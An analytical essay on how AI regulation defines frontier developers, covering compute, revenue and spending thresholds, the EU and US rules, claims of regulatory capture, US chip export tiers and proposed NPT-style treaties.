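When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would lower the American threshold to match the European one.

In October a federal bill with that number began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, attributed the bill to Anthropic and attacked it on social media. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies.

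This argument is strongest over the long term. In 2025, Epoch put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of dollars. If a run cost $40 million then and the price of computation halves every two years, it will cost $5 million in 2031, which many start-ups could raise. Better low-precision chips also let developers buy more operations with the same budget, and SB 53 counts all of those operations in full. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover small companies years before one of 10^26.

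The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend. Few start-ups train large models from scratch, and most build on other companies' models. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so adapting another company's very large model does not count. A federal law with the same clause would exclude nearly all of these start-ups, even with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The companies on Epoch's mid-2025 list were not small either; Inflection, for example, had raised more than a billion dollars. Better methods also help small developers, because a start-up that only wants to match last year's models needs fewer operations each year to do so.

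The bill's effect on start-ups depends heavily on whether it also sets a threshold for company size. Anthropic's recommendation concerned large developers, and SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under a similar threshold, a start-up could train a model using far more than 10^25 FLOP and still avoid most of the requirements.

Both sides have a stake. Sacks has invested in start-ups for much of his career. Anthropic already has the staff and procedures to comply, and a wider category would impose some of the same costs on rivals that have not yet paid them. McCandlish maintained that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and that more of its models would cross the line. He admitted that Anthropic can't see other companies' figures,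 so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. His disclosure also gave competitors information that laboratories normally keep secret, and a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have had little reason to do that.

Anthropic's position is at least some evidence against the expectation that developers below a threshold will keep quiet about it, because Anthropic, the efficient developer, asked for a lower one. It may be an unusual case, since Anthropic presents itself as concerned with safety and had endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

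California's government has since recommended baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow, in its recommendations of November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The exact threshold would then matter less, because the developer of a model just under it would avoid only the additional duties.

### Two more years for older models

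The AI Act also treats models differently depending on when they reached the European market. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies releasing new models there from that day had to comply immediately. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. This applies to both European classes, the hundreds of models above 10^23 and the few dozen above 10^25.

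This is a mild form of grandfathering. The Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026, so companies with older models gain about a year of real protection over those with newer ones. The privilege then expires automatically, like the head start that the ozone treaty gave to heavy users of CFCs. By then, few customers will still want a model from early 2025 that hasn't been improved.

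The European Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's life, which starts with its main pretraining run. A company that kept upgrading a base model from early 2025 could therefore argue that each version was still the old model and had until 2027 to comply. A newcomer with no model on the market before August 2025 could not make that argument. If the Commission accepted it, the August 2025 cutoff would give established developers a small reason to keep upgrading old models instead of training new ones.

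Some leniency makes practical sense because a developer that trained a model before the rules existed may not have kept the training data records that the AI Act requires, and nobody can collect them afterwards. Under the guidelines, such developers need not retrain their models where compliance would otherwise be impossible.

### Who gains as the line ages

Suppose that training a model to a given level of ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations with publicly known methods, but a leading laboratory has private methods that need only a quarter as many, or 7.5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would cover a follower's model trained with the public methods but exempt the leader's, although the two are equally capable. If the danger comes from what a model can do, there is no safety reason to treat them differently.

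A threshold of 10^25 operations initially covers both the leader and the follower. If everyone's methods improve threefold each year, after two years the leader needs 8.3 × 10^24 operations for that level of ability and the follower needs 3.3 × 10^25. The leader is then exempt again, while the follower is still covered. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore keeps the leader covered for only about two years.

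The leader's advantage depends on secrecy. If followers learn its methods within a few months, they soon need the same amount of compute as the leader, and the threshold applies to both equally. Followers can also need less compute than the leader if they distill its models or copy published work. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with reinforcement learning, came close to the best American reasoning model then on sale. Leaders and followers can therefore both stay below the threshold if they are efficient.

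An ageing threshold is most likely to catch developers with plenty of chips and ordinary methods. These could easily include a government-backed project or a rich company new to the field, since either can buy computing power faster than it can gain experience. Such a developer might cross 10^26 operations with a model that nobody regards as exceptional. It would then owe duties that a better laboratory avoids by training a stronger model with fewer operations, and it would have good reason to object to the threshold.

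The leading laboratories probably won't keep all their models below the threshold. They have the most chips as well as the best methods, and they still expect to gain from larger training runs. They will probably have a few enormous models above the threshold and a growing number of very capable ones below it, and only they will know exactly which models are above it.

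## Is frontier developer status a burden or a privilege?

American law so far attaches only duties to frontier developer status. Companies that qualify must publish documents and report accidents, and bills now in Congress would also make the largest ones pay for outside auditors. But the same few companies get to read some government rules before the public does, have government experts test their models, and ask for exemptions from competition law. Officials mostly grant these advantages by invitation, not under the statutory definition, and outsiders have no good way to challenge who is invited.

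### Compute, capability or company

SB 53 uses training compute to decide who is a frontier developer, and revenue to decide who is a large one. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, is classed as large and has more duties. Revenue is a practical test because companies already count it, auditors already check it, and a company with that much of it can afford a compliance department.

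Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is doing in AI. Saudi Aramco would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above the compute threshold, because its oil sales count. The laboratory Safe Superintelligence started in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without sales it could never be "large", although *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, puts its value at $32 billion.

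Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023 for companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. This relative definition never needs updating, because the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

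The Forum's definition would work badly as law. Somebody would have to choose the tests and rank the models, and a company could gain or lose duties because of a rival's release. Read literally, the definition also excludes a model that only equals the best. The Forum applies its own definition to applicants, which is normal for a club, but it means established companies judge whether a newcomer has reached the frontier.

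In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose defining which companies are regulated rather than which models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

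They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a maker can hardly make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. With banks, regulators supervise the whole company because careless management can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. An AI developer can likewise cause harm in ways that have little to do with any particular model, for example by letting a foreign government steal a training method or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff.

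Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a rule that applies to each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or running. That would cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations as well as the larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of using dangerous capabilities to decide which companies to regulate, because a developer has a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring it under regulation.

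Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposed spending threshold. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few developers the split would be easy to spot. The second objection is that if small developers also become able to build dangerous models, the threshold would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

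### What the duties cost

The main duties in SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets them out, are these:

- Large frontier developers publish a yearly safety framework, which explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.
- All frontier developers publish a report before or when they release a frontier model, with its intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.
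- All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- All of them must refrain from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks.

Like California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only large frontier developers face California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and they must also send the state quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, warns that these summaries could become a formality because they are due even when nothing has changed.

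Few figures on compliance costs have been published, but a rough calculation shows the likely scale. Suppose a compliance team has 25 people who cost $400,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, and 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. As a share of revenue, this fixed cost is forty times as large for the smaller company. But a training run of 10^26 operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the compliance team adds a few percent to what the company already has to spend.

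### Advantages without a statute

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. The companies get feedback on their models from government specialists, and officials get used to dealing with those companies. A smaller developer could benefit from the same tests, but the government has few testers and good reason to start with the strongest models.

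Leading laboratories can also influence standards without lobbying for them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require large developers' safety frameworks to incorporate widely accepted "industry approaches". Where no official standard exists, the industry approach is what the leading laboratories already do, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance based on their practice. A later entrant could then have to adopt procedures that its competitors designed for themselves and already follow, which would be a mild form of lock-in.

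A bigger advantage would be permission to coordinate with competitors, which has so far only been requested. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down its improvement of AI models. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so he asked Washington to mediate such talks or narrowly permit them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe has required much of the safety work he describes since August 2025. She also reports that in July more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a way to pace development, so the idea did not come only from executives.

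An antitrust waiver would need its own definition of who may take part. If it covered only the leaders, they could discuss their release schedules in private, and a smaller rival would hear the result afterwards. They could also agree to slow down in ways that protect their lead. A government mediator would make this harder, and a narrow waiver could confine the talks to safety. But whoever wrote the waiver would decide which companies could jointly set the pace for the rest.

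### The White House's classified threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created another definition, "covered frontier model". The order directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to meet the definition, which doesn't depend on training compute or revenue.

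A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners can then use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers get the model.

A test of ability catches efficient models that a compute threshold would miss. Because government experts run the test, a developer that has submitted a model cannot avoid the status by declining to look for dangerous skills. But the order covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't check it, and a developer whose model is near it has to ask the NSA whether the model meets it.

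The detailed framework that followed is secret too. Officials finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

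Some of the policy's contents have leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes some sense if these models are well behind the leading ones, as they were at the time. It will be harder to justify if one catches up, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

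The review is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, nonetheless describes the classified tests and the review period as significant institutional machinery. TechTarget adds that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

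The government has also shown that it can act against a developer without the framework. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticises the department for using improvised and possibly unlawful authority and for giving the company no due process. The threat of such action gives laboratories a strong reason to let officials see their next model early. For the leading laboratories, the review is therefore probably formally voluntary but hard to refuse, like a bank's cooperation with its supervisor. A small developer that officials never invited can't prove its goodwill by taking part.

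Participation does burden developers. If a new model would be six months ahead of its rivals, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that lead. The May draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have used up half, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Their push for a shorter review suggests that they didn't see it mainly as a privilege.

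### Did the leading companies write the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Applied to AI, this capture argument implies that leading laboratories will support duties that they can easily meet and their rivals can't. The leading laboratories have lawyers, safety staff and access to officials, and they know what the rules should look like because they have already written internal versions.

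Supporters of the current laws reply that the revenue test exempts small companies from the expensive duties, so the leaders mostly regulate themselves. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who backs the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case for tying duties to research spending. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he says the bill targets a "handful of companies" and not start-ups.

The lobbying record gives the capture argument limited support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the duties had mainly been a way to keep rivals out, more of the leading developers would probably have supported the bill.

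SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, dropped the mandatory annual audits, the shutdown mechanism and the penalties tied to training costs. These changes reduced the burden on the leading developers more than on anyone else. Most or all of the industry got less regulation, rather than regulation that hurt competitors.

New York's amendments are more ambiguous. According to the Reason Foundation, the distilled models that the state dropped from its law included some that cost as little as $5 million to build. Removing them helped start-ups that could afford to build such a model but not to hire a compliance team. It also helped leading laboratories, which sell small, cheap versions of their own large models. The original law also defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Switching to California's revenue test helped well-funded laboratories with little revenue,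 including some of the leaders' most serious potential rivals.

Critics have called Anthropic's draft federal bill both too broad and too weak. David Sacks warned that it would cover start-ups. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, arguably makes it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger rules later. Both criticisms can be right, since a law may cover many companies while requiring little of any of them, which would suit a leading developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

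Hashim's worry seems more serious. Training costs already keep most companies from developing frontier models, and compliance adds little to those costs. A weak law that Congress is reluctant to reopen would do more to entrench the leading companies, especially if it also blocked stricter state laws. But advocacy groups have access to lawmakers too. Semafor reports that they and the laboratories both commented on an unpublished Senate bill about catastrophic AI risks.

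### What each definition would do to three companies

The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, largely copies the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, would publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also sets a minimum revenue for ordinary frontier developers.

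Trahan, a Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers and adds two higher tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines by figures for the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, pass a yearly compliance audit and join a public register.
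- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation in the spending total, whether or not the company's accounts treat them as expenses. This should make the total hard to reduce through accounting choices. The Commerce Department could raise all of the thresholds by regulation, which would leave fewer companies regulated.

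Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. An open-weight developer earns $200 million a year and spends $500 million on AI. A start-up earns $10 million and spends $200 million. A leading laboratory earns $20 billion and spends $15 billion.

| Rule | Open-weight developer | Start-up | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release and incident reports | Release and incident reports | Also a safety framework and risk summaries |
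| Great American AI Act draft | Release and incident reports, if above the minimum revenue | Release and incident reports, if above the minimum revenue | Also a framework and a licensed auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Also a framework, audit and registration | Release and incident reports | Also a licensed verifier |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| White House review | Reportedly exempt | Invited if its model is capable enough | Invited if its model is capable enough |

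Every rule places only light duties on the start-up, even though it has trained a very large model. A more typical start-up, which adapts somebody else's model, would have no duties under SB 53. These two cases are the best evidence for the reply to the capture argument, and they help explain why critics of these laws usually talk about what the thresholds will cover in future.

The FRONTIER Act makes the biggest difference to the open-weight developer. The developer gives its main product away, so its revenue understates its activity, and the spending test corrects for that. Being covered would be expensive, since a $10 million compliance programme would take 5 percent of the developer's yearly revenue. The Commerce Department could also order any frontier developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, such an order would have little effect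 unless it came before release.

The FRONTIER Act would give the leading laboratory the heaviest duties but also legal protection. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. The laboratory could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so a laboratory facing something like the Fable export controls would be better off than it is today. Both the duties and the protections apply only to frontier models, so neither would apply to an equally capable model trained with fewer operations.

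In some ways, the revised bill is tougher on the leading developers than the draft was. It shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes, and three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. It also exempts middle-sized developers from the assessment of whether their safety measures are adequate. An industry leader trying to burden smaller rivals would have wanted the opposite. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the revision but called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

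Two Democrats and a Republican announced another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers over dangerous models, and would let states add stronger rules. The announcement refers to "frontier labs" without a compute, revenue or spending test, and the sponsors were still taking advice on the legislative text. The bill would surely cover the leading laboratory, but whether it covers the other two companies depends on a definition that lobbyists can still influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over such details have often held up legislation.

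California's proposal of November 2026 would add baseline standards for AI companies of every size. The leading laboratory probably meets any plausible baseline already. The open-weight developer and the start-up would also have to comply, as would thousands of companies that only adapt other people's models. If the baseline is a short disclosure form, the change will hardly matter. If it requires testing or audits, small companies will face a fixed cost that they now avoid under the revenue test, and the capture argument will be much stronger than it is against SB 53.

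## Are governments being sorted into classes for access to AI?

The United States has twice sorted other governments into classes for buying AI chips, first in January 2025 and again in November 2026. It can do this alone because American companies design most of the leading chips, and its export law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American tools. Several researchers have proposed treaties that would set such classes by agreement, usually citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a model or a warning.

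### Three tiers for four months

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Like the American computer rules of the 1990s, it put countries into tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and Taiwan. They could buy chips almost freely.
- The bottom tier was about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They could buy practically no advanced chips.
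- The middle tier was everybody else, from India, Israel and Poland to Brazil and Kenya. Each country had a quota.

The quota counted chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A middle-tier country could import chips with a combined rating of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though some buyers had separate limits.

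| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
|---|---|
| One small customer | 1,700 a year, outside the national quota |
| A whole country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| A country that signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 |
| A local company with American approval | 320,000 in each country by the end of 2027 |
| An approved company from the top tier | 7 percent of its own AI computing power in any one middle-tier country |

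If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a frontier model, as California now defines it, by putting its whole quota in one place. A run ten times larger would have occupied every chip for 19 months.

The framework also controlled model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. If a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company needed a licence to send its weights outside the top tier, with some exceptions for companies based in top-tier countries and for weights that anyone could already download.

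A middle-tier government could double its quota by signing an agreement, but it had no fixed route into the top tier, and only the Commerce Department could move it there. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, although they share a single market. Poland, which the United States had moved into its top tier for computer exports in 1999 for joining NATO, was again in the second tier.

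The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to comply. One of its objections was that the rule insulted dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The new president could drop the tiers without anyone's consent, and they had not yet become entrenched because hardly any company had finished building its business around them.

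### Which parts came back

The United States began with individual deals. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, the deal involved up to 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the old quota had allowed the whole country over three years. That November the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, under security and reporting conditions. An order in July 2025 had already set up a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models as packages.

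The Diffusion framework had also included security conditions and agreements between governments, but it published quotas, so a government could look up what it was entitled to. The later deals had no published quota, so governments had to negotiate for access. That probably suited Gulf states with money to invest in America, but I doubt it helped Kenya much.

The Commerce Department brought back country lists in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements on AI chips for three existing groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Officials drew up the three existing groups for other purposes. Group D:1 covers national security concerns and includes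 many former communist states, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under arms embargoes.

The new rule also sorts companies by nationality. In the five added countries, a qualifying buyer with an American parent needs no licence, though the exporter must report the sale. An American company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore be in a better class than a Malaysian company's. The Diffusion framework had favoured companies from top-tier countries in much the same way.

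The rule is mainly meant to close a gap in the existing controls, which let a Chinese company that cannot import a chip rent time on one abroad. It now requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says this brings remote access into line with physical shipment. It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

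China can still buy some chips under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced of these was the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's second tier, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build up its own chip industry. If China succeeds, its place in the American classification will matter much less.

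### The San Francisco pact

The State Department has also been recruiting governments to Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. It began in December 2025 with eleven states, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By then the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At that month's summit, nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

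On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that a smaller group had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Early press reports differ on how many governments signed. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), following the Financial Times, counted nine, and the list in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) leaves out Singapore. The caption to a State Department photograph published with *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign soon afterwards.

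The signatories promise stronger protection for sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile power a large military or intelligence advantage. A summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), reports that "sensitive technology" includes software, know-how, components, raw materials and the means of making them. The declaration also covers ports, power systems and communications networks. Five working groups will address issues such as supply chains and technology security.

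India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, half of the ten signatories, had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion framework. Canada had been in the top tier but was not in Pax Silica by mid-2026. Bean lists its absence among the criticisms of the group, along with the lack of any binding obligation. The inner circle had therefore changed a good deal within two years without any formal amendment. A country's standing seems to depend on what it can offer and how it gets on with Washington.

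Membership doesn't bring unrestricted access to chips either. BIS released its new rule on the same day that the State Department announced the declaration, and Singapore was on both lists. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in the missile group, D:4. At least three of America's nine partners in protecting AI technology therefore need American licences to buy chips.

China objected at once. On 16 November its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed drawing ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive circles, 金融界 reports. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. The description is fair enough, though China has an interest in making it, since the circle exists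 largely to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen four days later, on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This would go further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

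The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions. The joint text that the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin that day, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to talks on nuclear risks and proliferation but does not mention AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the military agreement is best treated as an understanding that Bessent has described.

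During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The agreement gives neither country a legal status that others lack. But American and Soviet diplomats settled most of the NPT between themselves before other governments saw a draft, and the AI dialogue would be a natural place for China and the United States to do the same for AI.

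### Three proposals for a treaty

In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield, a researcher associated with Cambridge, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he called an NPT for AI. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. A state could enter the favoured class by changing its laws, whereas the NPT limits its favoured class to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

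However, Belfield combines the agreement with a second institution, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the frontier training runs. A certified state outside the alliance could buy chips and still have no part in building the strongest models. The proposal does not include a full treaty text, so the amendment rule would have to be negotiated, and the states that make the chips would have most of the leverage.

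In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared several forms of control. One of them, "NPT+", combines a rule against the spread of a technology with norms on how the states that have it may use it. The norms address a weakness of the NPT, which demands little of the five nuclear-weapon states beyond negotiations. But NPT+ still starts by dividing states into those that have the technology and those that don't. It describes a type of regime and has no membership list or admission procedure, so a government outside the group would have to ask those inside to admit it.

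Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, and require clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent to be registered and monitored. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could do little harm by that measure.

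| Proposal | Who could train the strongest models? | How could a state change class? | Who could change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A US-led allied partnership | Certification brings chips, but not a place in the partnership | Left to negotiation |
| NPT+ | States that already have the technology | No set route | Left to negotiation |
| MIRI draft | Nobody, above 10^24 | The limit is the same for all | The treaty's technical body could revise the limits |

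The MIRI draft would grandfather in the countries that already have the best models, although it looks the most equal of the three because its limit on future training applies to Washington, Beijing and Nairobi alike. The draft is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, and many of the best current models took well over 10^24 operations to train. The countries that have them would keep them, and nobody else could train an equivalent. Even DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would be over the limit. The longer the limit lasted, the more it would benefit the leaders.

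That is not necessarily a reason to reject the agreement. If the authors are right about the danger, a frozen lead is a small drawback. The United States and China would also give up far more planned training than anyone else. The excluded states would still have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to existing models in return. Because the agreement would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China, the two would in practice have great influence over any revision, whatever the technical body recommended.

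### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Critics of an AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) argue that AI is harder to control than enriched uranium because it is software. Enriched uranium is scarce, heavy and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable hard drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the original.

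Supporters reply that inspectors should monitor chips, because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This seems right for training very large models but much less so for using them, since someone with a copied model needs only a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Better training methods also weaken any fixed compute limit over time. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which would be far harder to inspect than a data centre.

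A second objection is that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. A detonation either happens or doesn't, and other countries can usually detect it, whereas AI ability is a matter of degree and companies keep much of the evidence secret. The usual reply is that detonation was also a proxy for having nuclear weapons. Using it left out Israel's arsenal and South Africa's six bombs, but the NPT still functioned because nobody could dispute which states met its definition.

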